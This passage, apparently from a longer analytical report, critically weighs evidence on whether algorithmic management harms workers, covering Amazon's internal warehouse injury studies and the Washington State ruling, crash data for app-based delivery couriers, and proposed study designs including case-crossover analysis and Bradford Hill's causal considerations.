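Differences in the goods that warehouses handle are harder to rule out as an explanation. Amazon's robots carry shelves of items small enough to fit in a bin, and handling small items probably causes fewer crushed feet and more sore wrists, with or without robots. Comparing each warehouse before and after it introduced robots would help, but a warehouse built for robots has no earlier period without them. Researchers then have to compare different warehouses, and they can adjust only for recorded differences.

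Amazon also manages workers differently at its robotic sites. Internal company papers, reproduced in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, show that these sites issued 57% of warnings to workers from 2019 to autumn 2020 but accounted for 50% of the labour. That is about a third more warnings per unit of labour than at other sites. In a 2020 article by the investigative outlet Reveal, preserved in the AI Incident Database, workers and former safety staff said the company had used the robots to raise quotas beyond what people could safely meet. The 77% may therefore include the effects of higher targets and stricter discipline, which an employer could change while keeping the robots.

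Other comparisons seem to contradict the study. Engadget reported Reveal's finding that serious injuries were 50% more common at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% higher than the rate at other sites. But Reveal counted any injury that led to days off or restricted work as serious, which can include a strained wrist. The table uses invented numbers for 4,000 workers at each kind of site to show how both results could be true.

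| Injuries | Without robots | With robots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| Non-severe, restricted duty | 100 | 177 | 1.77 |
| Non-severe, other | 100 | 177 | 1.77 |
| "Serious" by Reveal's definition (first two rows) | 140 | 201 | 1.44 |
| All | 240 | 378 | 1.58 |

Amazon has said that its recordable and lost-time injury rates in 2022 were both lower at robotic sites than at other sites. Differences in how injuries are defined can't explain why this conflicts with the table, because the total there rises too. Conditions may have changed after 2020, or Amazon's comparison may reflect differences in the goods handled, since the sites without robots include those for bulky items.

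### Project Soteria and the spring of 2020

Amazon started Project Soteria to find out which of its pandemic policies had caused a sudden fall in injuries. In its North American warehouses, the total injury rate, which includes first-aid cases, dropped from 30.4 in the first 11 weeks of 2020 to 21.5 over the next 29, and the recordable rate from 7.2 to 5.4. Soteria's analysts assembled 28 weeks of data on 422,895 workers, covering 42 variables that included age, time in the job, weight lifted, work rate and warnings.

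They concluded that three policies had reduced reported injuries most: offering unlimited unpaid leave, replacing first-aid rooms with staff who came to the worker, and pausing warnings for slow or inaccurate work. According to their model, introducing the leave and the pause before the pandemic measures began would have cut the probability of injury by 42%. This is hard to believe given the dates in the Senate HELP Committee's appendix.

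| Change | Began in 2020 | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited unpaid leave | 6 March | 30 April |
| Extra $2 an hour | 15 March | 30 May |
| Pause in speed and quality warnings | 18 March | Quality warnings resumed in September, speed warnings in October |
| Online orientation for new staff | 23 March | Still running in October |
| Social distancing | 1 April | Still running in October |
| First-aid rooms closed | 14 April | Still running in October |

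Six policies began within 40 days. Amazon also stopped monitoring work rates in early March and announced 175,000 new jobs, and the share of warehouse workers aged 18 to 24 rose from 23% to about 32%. Soteria's analysts estimated the effects of most policies by comparing injuries before and after each start date. But the pause in warnings began only three days after the pay rise, so the comparisons for those two policies covered almost the same periods.

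Some of the fall probably came from underreporting. The analysts suspected that workers stopped mentioning minor aches once the first-aid rooms closed. The share of injured workers who insisted on seeing a doctor the same day rose from 7.6% to 9.9% after the closures, as it would if minor cases had dropped out of the count. But missing first-aid cases can't explain why recordable injuries also fell by a quarter.

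#### Warnings, leave and work rate

At robotic sites, workers without a warning had a 0.51% chance of injury, compared with 1.02% after a first performance warning and 1.2% after a second or final one. These are probably weekly risks, since 0.51% a week is about 26 injuries per 100 workers a year. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that fear of warnings made them work faster and less safely.

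But the chance of injury was also 1.1% after a warning about mistakes, which should make people slow down. Soteria's analysts therefore suspected that stress, not speed, raised the risk. It is just as plausible that something else led to both the warnings and the injuries. New workers tend to be slower, make more mistakes and get hurt more often, and a picker with a sore wrist may work slowly and make mistakes before reporting it.

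The evidence that flexible time off prevents injuries is weaker than the Committee's summary suggests. The Committee reports that every 15 extra hours of leave reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%, but that figure comes from a regression that Soteria's paper describes as "not a causal model". If the published coefficients are per hour, 15 more hours of vacation were associated with 30% lower odds of injury, and 15 more hours of paid personal time with 15% lower odds. For unpaid leave, which the team wanted to expand, the difference was only about 1%. The regression also counted the leave workers had not yet used. Someone who had been taking days off for a bad back would have little left by the time they reported the injury.

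Work rate was one of the factors most strongly correlated with injury, but Soteria claimed causal estimates only for company policies. Its analysts warned that many of the other variables rose and fell together, which made the estimates unstable. They also found little sign that end-of-shift tiredness caused injuries. Only 16.5% of injuries with a recorded time happened in the last two and a half hours, a quarter of a ten-hour shift. However, some people leave early or report pain the next day, and over a quarter of the records gave no time of injury.

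Amazon's leaders rejected the team's first proposals and asked for ways to reduce injuries without slowing the work. The team then modeled the trade-off between speed and injuries. In the model's solution, pickers could go from 283 to 341 items an hour with no extra injuries if Amazon made several other changes, including raising the share of workers with warnings from 0.5% to 4.3%. The Committee points out that this contradicts the team's earlier finding that warnings were linked to more injuries. For packers, the solution included a speed 2.3 times the current one. Results like these are a reason to distrust the model, whether they support Amazon or its critics.

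Amazon did adopt one of Soteria's ideas, sending automatic warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but it later went back to 5%.

### Core AI and the "frailty" of slower workers

In 2022 Soteria proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot delivered a new shelf. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the analysis. Core AI obtained daily records for pickers and stowers (who put items on the shelves) at 58 warehouses from May 2020 to March 2022, covering about 24 million days of work.

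It analysed the relationship between speed and recordable injuries in several ways. The results for pickers below come from the Senate HELP Committee's appendix and are converted to show the effect of picking 10 fewer items an hour.

| Comparison | Change in injuries per 100 pickers a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slower and faster workers | +0.37 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Slower and faster days at the same site | +0.16 | −0.09 to 0.41 |
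| Unexpectedly quiet and busy days | +0.14 | −0.31 to 0.58 |

In the first comparison, slower workers got hurt more. Core AI suggested that productive workers might also be less prone to injury, and called this proneness "frailty", a standard statistical term for hidden differences in risk. The team raised frailty as a reason not to conclude that speed protects people, and wrote that its results did not show that Amazon could safely raise the work rate. The Senate HELP Committee instead took the word as blaming workers for their injuries.

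Reverse causation is another possible explanation. One worker in Pennsylvania told the Committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour but could manage only 55 after hurting his shoulder. Core AI couldn't check how fast people had worked before they got hurt, because its data had no identifiers for tracking a person from one day to the next. The data also had no target rates. Core AI acknowledged both gaps, and noted that a high target might make people rush and injure themselves.

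The third comparison largely avoids these problems because it uses unexpected changes in a whole warehouse's workload, which one picker's sore shoulder can't cause. Pickers handled about 20 more items an hour on the days with the most unexpected work, and 29 fewer on the days with the least. Core AI found no significant effect on injuries, but the confidence interval is wide. Pickers at robotic sites averaged about 266 items an hour in August 2021, so 10 fewer would be a cut of about 4%. If injuries were exactly proportional to speed, that cut would lower a rate of 7 injuries per 100 workers by 0.26. This is inside the interval, so the result is compatible with injuries halving if speed were halved.

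The second comparison is more precise, and its interval excludes a fall of 0.26. This is the best evidence in the documents against a large immediate effect of speed. It is not conclusive, because crowded bins slow pickers down and, according to Soteria, also force them into more awkward movements.

All three comparisons matched injuries with the pace of work on the same day. The repetition theory mostly predicts gradual damage, so Core AI's analysis did not really test it.

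The results on Soteria's proposal were also mixed. Fifteen more seconds between shelves was associated with about 0.3 fewer injuries per 100 pickers a year, but about 0.3 more per 100 stowers. Core AI advised against testing longer gaps, and Amazon dropped the idea. Given the conflicting results, a small trial for pickers would have been reasonable. Core AI recommended testing paid breaks or more leave instead, but Amazon tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers and concluded that they reduced recordable MSDs.

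### Correlations, job rotation and a limit on picking

Amazon's Business Intelligence team compared monthly injury rates with three measures of productivity from January 2017 to April 2022. The correlations were strong at robotic sites (0.66 to 0.76) but ranged from −0.17 to 0.28 at the other three types of warehouse. This pattern would make sense if speed mattered most where robots keep a steady flow of shelves coming. But the team did not adjust for any other factors, and each correlation rests on only 64 months. Seasonal factors, such as overtime or the number of new staff, could affect both injuries and productivity. In November 2018, robotic sites handled fewer items per hour than in January (75 compared with 79), yet their recordable injury rate was higher (11.5 compared with 8.1).

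#### The job-rotation pilot

In a pilot from April to June 2021, a warehouse in Kent, Washington, tried to move pickers to other tasks after about three quarters of a shift. Musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs) fell by 50% compared with the first 13 weeks of the year, and the difference from other robotic sites was statistically significant. But MSDs fell by even more at five sites outside the pilot and more than doubled at six others, so swings this large were common. The usual significance test is also unreliable with only one site in the pilot.

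Pickers also slowed down, from an average of about 300 items an hour to 264, which could account for some of the improvement. The Senate HELP Committee states that actual rates ended up higher than at the start, but the tables in its appendix show a rise only after adjusting for how full the bins were. Amazon's analysts attributed the slowdown to fuller bins and less experienced pickers. New workers usually get hurt more often, which makes the fall in MSDs a little more impressive.

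#### Project Elderwand

In Project Elderwand, Amazon's ergonomists tried to find a safe limit on the number of items a worker picks per shift. They used a computer model of the body to add up the compression on a picker's lower back over a ten-hour shift. The total passed their recommended maximum between 1,690 and 1,940 picks, depending on posture and use of the ladder. They chose the top of that range as the limit. The average picker at a robotic site was handling 2,398 items a shift.

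Elderwand's paper predicts that the limit would reduce the risk of MSDs by 19.1%. This equals the percentage reduction in picks, (2,398 − 1,940) / 2,398, so the prediction assumes that risk is proportional to the number of picks. But the same paper estimates that each extra 100 picks raises risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which means 458 fewer picks would reduce risk by only about 3% to 4%. Neither figure comes from counting injuries. The model supports the idea that more picking strains the back, but it can't show how many injuries the limit would prevent.

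The team planned to find out with a randomised trial at the 60 robotic sites with the highest rates of MSDs among pickers. At 25 of those sites, the trial would have imposed the limit of 216 items an hour for four months, with software pausing the work of anyone who exceeded it. The trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in MSDs, but it would almost certainly have missed a 4% fall.

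Amazon first planned a test at one site to check for disruption to its operations. Its lawyers later told the Senate HELP Committee that the tool had not worked effectively, and a company witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit. This software failure is not evidence about whether slower picking prevents injuries. Amazon did not then impose the limit, although it could have lowered the pace more simply by reducing the target.

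### Amazon's reply and the Washington State ruling

Amazon argues that Soteria's methods were flawed and that Core AI refuted its findings. Austin Nichols of Core AI testified that Soteria had not properly accounted for confounders, and he rejected its conclusion that pausing warnings had reduced injuries. This criticism is fair, given how many policies changed in spring 2020. But Core AI examined only the proposal to slow the robots, and did so two years after Amazon's leaders had turned down Soteria's first recommendations. The Senate HELP Committee points out that those leaders had objected to the effect on productivity, not to the statistics.

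The Committee's conclusion that Amazon knew speed caused injuries and chose not to act goes further than its evidence. Amazon gave the Committee eight internal documents on these studies but none of the underlying data, so Committee staff couldn't rerun either analysis. The staff could show that Amazon's analysts had repeatedly warned of a possible link and that the company had rejected several proposals to reduce the risk, but not that the proposals would have worked.

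The Committee learned of the studies from a legal case in Washington State, whose labour department issued four citations against Amazon in 2021 and 2022. The last was for a "willful" violation, because the department had already cited the company for similar hazards (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*). Amazon appealed to the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, and a judge dismissed all four citations in July 2024. According to Amazon, the judge ruled that the state lacked sufficient evidence that the pace of work was hazardous (Claims Journal, 2024). *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), a summary by the Washington Retail Association, a trade group, adds that the judge found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs.

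The full board upheld the decision in October 2024. The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported that the department planned to appeal to the superior court, which could try the case again on the same record. In December, the Committee's report still described an appeal as planned.

The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard witnesses from both sides under cross-examination, which the Committee's staff did not. But the judge was deciding whether the department had proved its case about particular jobs at a few warehouses, and a moderate effect is very hard to prove at that scale. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a slower pace would prevent injuries.

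### The experiment that could settle it

Soteria, Elderwand and Core AI all concluded that Amazon needed an experiment. The most useful one would change targets and warnings separately, because Soteria's results suggest that the threat of discipline might do harm even if it doesn't make anyone work faster. Amazon could randomly assign its robotic sites to four groups, changing only targets in the first, only warnings in the second, both in the third and neither in the fourth.

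| Group | Target | Automatic warnings for slow work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | Yes |
| 2 | Current | No |
| 3 | 216 items an hour | Yes |
| 4 | 216 items an hour | No |

If musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs) fell in groups 3 and 4 and pickers there had slowed down, speed would be the likely cause. If MSDs fell in group 2 even though pickers there worked as fast as before, the likely cause would be the warnings. Outside researchers should ask workers, including those who leave, about pain every month. No group would have to work faster than it does now.

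The trial would need to be larger than Elderwand's, because detecting a 10% fall in MSDs takes about six times as much data as detecting a 25% fall. Elderwand planned 100 site-months under the limit (25 sites for four months). Sixty sites that each spent ten months under the lower target and ten under the current one would provide 600 site-months at each target.

Amazon could learn much sooner from records it already has. Core AI asked for worker identifiers, which would let analysts follow each picker over time, and Amazon could add each shift's target. Analysts could then relate each musculoskeletal disorder (MSD) to the picker's targets and pace over the previous two or three months, with a lag of a few weeks. If repetition causes gradual damage, pickers with higher targets earlier should have more MSDs later, even if speed and injuries on the same day appear unrelated.

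## Measuring harm among delivery riders and drivers

Amazon has records of its warehouse workers' hours, pace and injuries, so the dispute there is mostly about how to interpret them. For couriers who work through apps, basic figures are often missing. A platform's records show when a courier was logged in, but the company may never hear about a crash. Hospital staff may treat a broken wrist without asking whether the patient was working, and nobody routinely adds up the hours one person works for different apps.

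### Crashes that nobody counts as work injuries

Most app couriers are self-employed, so no employer has to log their injuries. Some also don't report their crashes. ZNetwork describes a Georgetown University study of 41 delivery workers in Washington, DC, in which 23% reported a collision at work and several said they were afraid to tell the company about crashes. One who did call after a car hit him said the company urged him to finish the delivery.

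Police and hospital records rarely supply the missing data. Sarkies, Hemmert and colleagues (2022) explain in *The human impact of commercial delivery cycling injuries* that official crash data in New South Wales, Australia, cover only incidents on public roads that someone reports to the police. The data therefore omit couriers who fall in a car park or who ride on without reporting a crash.

Researchers read the hospital notes of 368 adults who came to a Sydney emergency department with cycling injuries between May 2019 and April 2020. They identified 43 as delivery cyclists and 153 as other cyclists. For the remaining 172 (47%), the notes had an entry such as "fell off bike" but no reason for the journey. Delivery work could therefore account for between 12% and 58% of the injuries. Workers' compensation paid for the treatment of only eight of the 43 known delivery cyclists, so a study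 of compensation claims would have missed more than four in five of them.

### Why hours matter

Suppose two platforms each have 10 crashes a year per 100 riders, but riders average 500 hours a year on the first and 1,500 on the second.

| Platform | Riders | Hours per rider | Total hours | Crashes | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Second | 100 | 1,500 | 150,000 | 10 | 67 |

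The platforms look equally safe when harm is counted per rider, but an hour's work on the first is three times as dangerous. Published figures often leave out hours worked. *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services* (2025) cites an official count from Shanghai of 325 crashes involving parcel and food couriers in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries. Without the couriers' hours or mileage, nobody can tell whether that is high.

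New York City has come closest to counting delivery workers' hours. *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022) draws on login and trip records that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection subpoenaed from the four apps that make 99% of the city's app deliveries. In the last quarter of 2021, 219,787 accounts made at least one delivery. By matching phone numbers and surveying workers, the department estimated that these accounts belonged to only 122,104 people, 56% of whom used more than one app. The accounts logged 20.21 million hours, but the true total was 17.16 million because people were sometimes logged in to two apps at once. A crash rate would look 15% too low if it were calculated from the raw hours, and 44% too low if it counted each account as a person.

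Turnover was high too. About 39% of the phone numbers were used for deliveries in no more than two weeks of the quarter. A survey sent out months later will miss many of these people, including any who quit because they got hurt.

Couriers also spent 39% of their working time waiting for an order, usually without pay. Waiting is safer than riding, so a change in waiting time can change the number of crashes per hour logged in even if nobody rides differently. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection predicted that a minimum hourly pay rate would lead apps to reduce waiting, raising deliveries from 1.6 to 2.5 an hour. If the risk per delivery stayed the same, crashes per hour would rise by 56%. Researchers should therefore report crashes per delivery and per mile as well as per hour logged in.

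Officials used the same records to estimate a death rate. They found 19 deaths among the city's restaurant couriers between January 2021 and June 2022, or 30 per 100,000 full-time workers a year, compared with seven in construction. With so few deaths, the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 46, but even the lower figure is more than twice the construction rate. Officials identified the deaths through news reports, social media and advocates, and often couldn't establish whether the victim worked for an app or a restaurant, so the rate covers both. It shows that delivering food in New York is dangerous, but not whether the apps add to the danger.

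### What surveys and street observation have found

Most of the evidence comes from asking riders. *A Price Too High* (Laskaris, Hussein and colleagues, 2024) analyses injuries in the New York department's survey. *Road collisions more likely for takeaway riders in the gig economy* (European Transport Safety Council, 2022) summarises a British survey of motorcyclists. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 sources, some from other countries. Researchers in Brisbane instead observed cyclists on the street (Queensland University of Technology, 2022).

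| Place | Sample | Exposure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1,650 current app couriers | Delivery as main job or side job | 27.6% and 10.3% had ever been injured | Few people answered, and former couriers were left out |
| Britain | 319 motorcycle food riders | Platform work or direct employment | 25% and 7% had a collision that damaged the bike | Pay, job security and software all differ |
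| Guangzhou, China | Food riders with a median week of 63 hours | Working at least 55 hours a week | More occupational stress and accumulated fatigue | Measures hours, not software |
| Colombia | 248 food riders | Stress-related factors and fatigue | Both predicted accidents at work | An accident can also cause stress |
| Brisbane | 2,274 delivery riders and 1,127 private cyclists | Carrying a food bag | Little difference in running red lights | Observers couldn't see deadlines or count crashes |

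None of these studies compared riders who had tight deadlines with similar riders who had loose ones. They also used job type, hours or stress as a substitute for direct questions about how software was used to manage workers. The drivers in the Swedish logistics survey, most of whom were employees, at least answered such questions.

In New York, people whose main job was delivery had 2.39 times the injury prevalence of those who did it on the side, after adjustment for personal characteristics and length of time in the work. Adjusting for vehicle reduced the ratio to 2.02, and adjusting for weekly hours reduced it to 1.61 (95% interval 1.20 to 2.16). Much of the difference therefore seems to come from spending longer on the road, often on an e-bike or moped. The remaining 61% higher prevalence could reflect rushing, but the hours adjustment used only three broad bands, and main-job couriers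 may work longer within each band. Only 6.5% of the couriers contacted gave usable answers to the city's survey. Laskaris and colleagues note that all respondents worked through an app, so the survey can't separate the dangers of delivery from those of platforms.

In response to the New York findings, a company representative told Gothamist that couriers can decline an unsafe delivery without penalty. Being free to refuse would reduce the pressure on couriers. However, the city's report found that some apps make future earning opportunities depend on how many offers a courier accepts. A better survey would ask couriers what happened the last time they refused an order.

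The British survey found more risk-taking among platform riders than among riders employed directly by restaurants. Time pressure led 56% of platform riders to speed, compared with 39% of restaurant riders, and 21% to ride through red lights, compared with 12%. The largest gap was in distraction by the phone, which affected 57% of platform riders and 21% of restaurant riders. This risk is also the most directly connected to the software, because platform riders accept jobs on their phones. An app could reduce it by holding offers until the rider stops.

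In the Brisbane study, about 24% of all cyclists who faced a red light failed to stop, and the rate differed little between those delivering food and the rest. The study observed cyclists directly, so its results don't depend on riders reporting their own behaviour accurately. The similar rates are evidence that couriers don't ride more recklessly than other cyclists. But a courier who runs the same share of red lights as a commuter, and rides for eight hours instead of one, will run far more of them.

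Xu and colleagues conclude that it is plausible but not established that deadlines in China cause fatigue, which leads to risky riding and crashes. Most of the studies surveyed riders only once and relied on self-reported exposure. A study in Hangzhou found that riders took risks even when they recognised the danger, mainly because of income pressure and deadlines. Another Chinese study, by Jing and colleagues, found 23% higher odds of injury among riders who depended on platform income, partly because of heavier workloads. Neither study separates the effect of short deadlines from that of low fees that force riders to take more orders.

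The evidence on distress has similar problems. *Life against algorithmic management*, a 2025 study of Chinese riders, found that ranking systems and punishments predicted burnout. Exhausted riders may also deliver late and receive more penalties, so the relationship could run in both directions.

*Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a meta-analysis, combined 11 studies and found that 25% of workers had been in a road accident, with an interval of 24% to 26%. The interval is narrow, but the estimate doesn't account for how many hours they had worked, and pooling more surveys won't solve this problem.

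### What riders' posts can show

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, analysed 10,103 comments from Douyin, a Chinese short-video app. They collected the comments in March 2025 by searching for words such as "rider", then used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same comments. They labelled the five resulting groups physical exhaustion, social devaluation, disciplinary distress, injury vulnerability and health-protection deficit. "Running a red light" was the most prominent phrase in the injury group, and lateness, complaints and fines featured in the disciplinary group.

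The labels need to be read with caution. The ten most prominent words in the "physical exhaustion" group include "order", "delivery time" and "customer", but none refers to tiredness or pain. A panel that included 25 experienced riders agreed that the five categories matched their working lives, which supports the choice of themes but doesn't measure anyone's health.

The scores for emotional tone are less convincing. A program rated English translations of the comments from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the weighted average for physical exhaustion was 73. Li and colleagues suggest that riders accept time pressure as routine. But they also report that more than 70% of comments on every topic were neutral, with scores between 40 and 60. Given the published percentages, a simple average for physical exhaustion couldn't exceed about 67 even if every positive comment scored 100. The weighting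 would have to favour positive comments heavily to produce a 73.

They also describe pressure "cascading" from deadlines to punishment to injury. Their evidence is a network that linked two words if they appeared in the same comment. These links have no direction, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't show which problem came first.

Their interviews with 32 riders in Chongqing are more informative about how deadlines might cause crashes. Twenty-seven said the countdown forced them to break traffic rules, while five said they refused to. One explained that the countdown often began before the restaurant had started cooking, so a slow kitchen could leave only a few minutes for the ride. Researchers could test this by comparing riders' speeds after slow and fast food preparation.

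Posts are useful for finding such complaints and for learning the words riders use, which helps in writing questionnaires. If posts are dated, a sudden rise in complaints about lateness could alert investigators to an unannounced change in the app. But investigators can't calculate an injury rate from posts, because nobody knows how many riders or hours they represent. The number of comments may also be a poor guide to harm, since an angry rider may write 50 and a rider in hospital none. Douyin's users are also younger and more urban than riders in general.

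### Insurance and platform records

Insurance records could provide data on both crashes and exposure. All 32 riders in the Chongqing study had commercial accident insurance, paid for by a daily deduction from their pay. An insurer could therefore calculate claims per day of cover, which would account for exposure better than claims per rider, although a rider might work two hours in a day or twelve. But the riders typically dealt with accidents themselves, so claims would miss many crashes. None of the 47 sources in the Chinese review is an analysis of insurance claims.

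Platform records are much more detailed, but researchers have used them mainly to study pay. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) uses records of individual trips across several apps to study a Seattle law that set a minimum payment per delivery from January 2024. It compares the earnings and employment of people who had been delivering in Seattle before the law with those of other workers. Adding crash reports to the same design could show whether the law made riders safer.

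The effect of a higher payment on crashes is hard to predict. Couriers might reach their daily income target sooner and go home, or they might be more tempted to squeeze in one more delivery. Couriers could ask the app companies for their records under data protection law, and in some EU countries under the Platform Work Directive, but they would still have to report the crashes themselves.

### Comparing riders with themselves

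A case-crossover study doesn't need the missing denominator because it compares each rider with themselves at another time. Researchers start with riders who crashed and record the conditions in, say, the 15 minutes before the crash, including whether a bonus was on offer. They then record the same conditions for the same rider at a control time, such as the same hour a week earlier. If bonuses don't affect crashes, they should be about as common at the control times as before the crashes.

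Suppose 300 riders crashed while working.

| | Bonus at the control time | No bonus at the control time |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus before the crash | 40 | 60 |
| No bonus before the crash | 30 | 170 |

The 210 riders whose bonus status was the same both times provide no information about the effect of bonuses. Among the others, 60 had a bonus on offer only before the crash and 30 only at the control time. The odds ratio is therefore 60 / 30 = 2.0, meaning the odds of a crash were about twice as high when a bonus was on offer. The same formula as for a rate ratio, with 60 and 30 as the counts, gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.1.

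This comparison removes the influence of anything about a rider that stays the same from one week to the next, such as age, skill, temperament or a badly maintained bike, but not the influence of rain. Customers order more food in the rain, apps offer bonuses to get riders out, and wet roads cause crashes with or without a bonus. Suppose 44 of the 90 informative riders had the same weather at both times, and 24 of those 44 had a bonus only before the crash and 20 only at the control time. The odds ratio among them is 24 / 20 = 1.2, with an interval of about 0.7 to 2.2. Most of the apparent effect has gone, and 44 riders are too few to determine whether any remains.

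Comparing the same hour and weekday deals with most of the rush-hour problem, but a football match or a closed road could still raise both bonuses and risk. A platform could address this by randomly choosing which wet evenings have a bonus. That raises an ethical problem if bonuses are dangerous, so it would be better to randomly remove bonuses the platform already planned to offer and compensate riders for the lost income.

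The rider must also have been working at the control time. Someone asleep or at another job can't receive a bonus, so counting those hours would make bonuses look dangerous simply because they occur during work. But if bonuses cause harm by keeping people on the road for ten hours instead of six, comparing one working period with another will miss much of that harm.

The method also needs an exposure that changes. If every order has a 30-minute deadline, researchers can't compare different deadlines, but they can compare the minutes left on the countdown. App records measure exposure better than memory does, since most people remember the minutes before a crash more clearly than an ordinary day.

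None of the 47 sources in the Chinese review used this design. A study of ride-hailing drivers came closer. It sampled drivers' experiences repeatedly and found that skipped meals and lack of sleep impaired attention and driving, but it did not test the effects of bonuses or deadlines.

### Is it the software, the pay or the job?

Even a well-matched study of bonuses might not show that the software caused the harm, because a restaurant owner who assigns orders by telephone can also offer an extra €2 per delivery on a wet night. Piece-rate pay rewards speed whether software or a person assigns the orders, so researchers need to vary the pay and the software separately.

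| Who assigns orders | Pay per delivery | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| An app | Most Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash couriers in New York in 2022 | Relay couriers in New York in 2022 |
| A restaurant manager | Restaurant couriers with a fee for each order | Restaurant couriers with an hourly wage |

Comparing couriers within a row would help isolate the effect of pay, and comparing them within a column would help isolate the effect of the software. The British survey compared platform riders, who were typically paid per delivery, with riders employed directly by restaurants, so its result may combine the effects of pay, software and employment status.

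New York had a rare chance to compare injuries among couriers paid by the hour with injuries among those paid mostly by the trip. Relay paid $12.50 an hour, including waiting time, while the other large apps mostly paid per trip. The city could match survey answers to each person's app records to identify people who worked only for Relay or only for another app. But hourly pay wouldn't have removed the reward for speed, because tips made up half of couriers' earnings across the four apps. Relay's couriers may also have differed from the others in their vehicles, hours and neighbourhoods.

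Traffic danger also makes harm from algorithmic management harder to isolate. In New York, injuries were 2.3 times as common among e-bike and moped riders as among car drivers, after adjustment for hours and other differences. A company that moved from cars to e-bikes could therefore see injuries rise without changing its deadlines. In Sydney, delivery cyclists were far more likely than other cyclists to arrive at hospital between 8 p.m. and midnight, but many people order dinner then, so more delivery cyclists may be on the road. Researchers would have to count both kinds of cyclist on the same streets at the same hours to learn whether delivery adds to the danger.

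A lack of employment protection can also harm couriers, whatever software manages them. A courier without sick pay may ride with a sore wrist or a fever, and one without insurance may delay treatment. Chinese platforms use both "dedicated" riders, who belong to a delivery station, and "crowdsourced" riders, who choose when to log in. Comparing the two groups on the same app might show how much the working arrangement contributes to harm, if both face the same deadlines and penalties. Xu and colleagues found too few studies that analysed these groups separately.

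The cleanest test of the software would change only the delivery countdown and leave fees and bonuses alone. In randomly chosen districts, a platform could start the countdown when the food is ready instead of when the customer orders. If riders have 200 crashes per million hours worked, detecting a 20% fall would require about 1.8 million hours in each group, before allowing for similarities among riders in the same district. New York's couriers worked nearly ten times that many hours in one quarter. The platform would also have to ask every rider about crashes, including those who stopped working, and guarantee that reporting a crash would not affect their account.

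## How much harm can be attributed to the software

A trial that started the delivery countdown later would show whether the change prevents crashes, but not whether the countdown caused one rider's broken wrist. Arguments about software and health often mix up questions like these. In the case of Ana, the packer with a sore shoulder and a target of 400 items an hour, we can ask whether such targets injure shoulders at all, how many injuries they cause in her warehouse, and whether her target caused her own injury.

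### Does the software cause harm at all?

Epidemiologists often judge whether an association is causal using nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) set out in *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine. The considerations help researchers decide whether another explanation is at least as likely as cause and effect. Hill did not mean them as a checklist. None can prove causation, and an association can be causal without meeting any particular one. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, a later review, notes that researchers now apply them to single studies as well as to whole bodies of evidence.

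| Consideration | Evidence on algorithmic management | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strength (a large association) | Distress 2.12 times as common under high exposure in Sweden, but only 6% higher odds of stress per function across Europe | Weakly met |
| Consistency (similar results in different studies) | Surveys broadly agree, but Amazon's internal studies conflict | Weakly met |
| Specificity (a link with particular harms only) | Monitoring linked to all five complaints in the European survey | Not met |
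| Temporality (exposure comes first) | Most surveys measured software and health at the same time | Untested |
| Gradient (more exposure, more harm) | Complaints rise with the amount of software | Met, but only in self-reports |
| Plausibility (a believable mechanism) | Repetition, time pressure with little control, pay that rewards risk | Met |
| Coherence (fits other known facts) | No clear link with pain among Swedish warehouse workers | Weakly met |
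| Experiment (harm falls when exposure falls) | Amazon planned a trial of slower picking but never ran it | Untested |
| Analogy (similar causes do similar harm) | Crashes may have risen after US lorry drivers had to log hours electronically | Weakly met |

Hill put strength first because a very large association is hard to explain away. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and any hidden cause powerful enough to produce that gap should have been easy to find. Their death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most twice as high, and Hill found it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise explained that difference. The Swedish ratio for distress is in this smaller range. Hill also warned against dismissing a cause because its association is slight.

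Agreement between the surveys is limited evidence because most of them use the same method and could share the same bias. Hill borrowed an example in which researchers asked patients with stomach ulcers about recent crises at home and compared them with hernia patients. Someone whose marriage has just collapsed still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but can put off a hernia operation. The hernia patients in hospital would therefore report few crises, and the comparison would exaggerate the link between crises and ulcers however often it was repeated. Similarly, if unhappy workers notice monitoring more, another survey will find the same association between monitoring and unhappiness. A study that measured exposure from company logs would add more evidence than another survey.

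Workers who report monitoring also report more fatigue, stress, pain, headaches and accidents. Chronic stress could contribute to all of these, but a general tendency to answer yes to questions about problems could produce the same pattern. Hill found a more specific pattern when he studied Lancashire cotton mills. Workers in the dustiest room had over three times as much respiratory illness as their colleagues but no more illness of other kinds, which suggested that the dust was the cause.

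Müller and colleagues found that the probability of each complaint rose in an almost straight line as the number of software functions went from zero to three. Harm from the software could produce this pattern, but so could a reporting bias, if the most distressed workers notice the most software. Workers with more functions also reported slightly more stressors such as time pressure (a correlation of 0.19), which fits the theory but could also reflect badly run companies.

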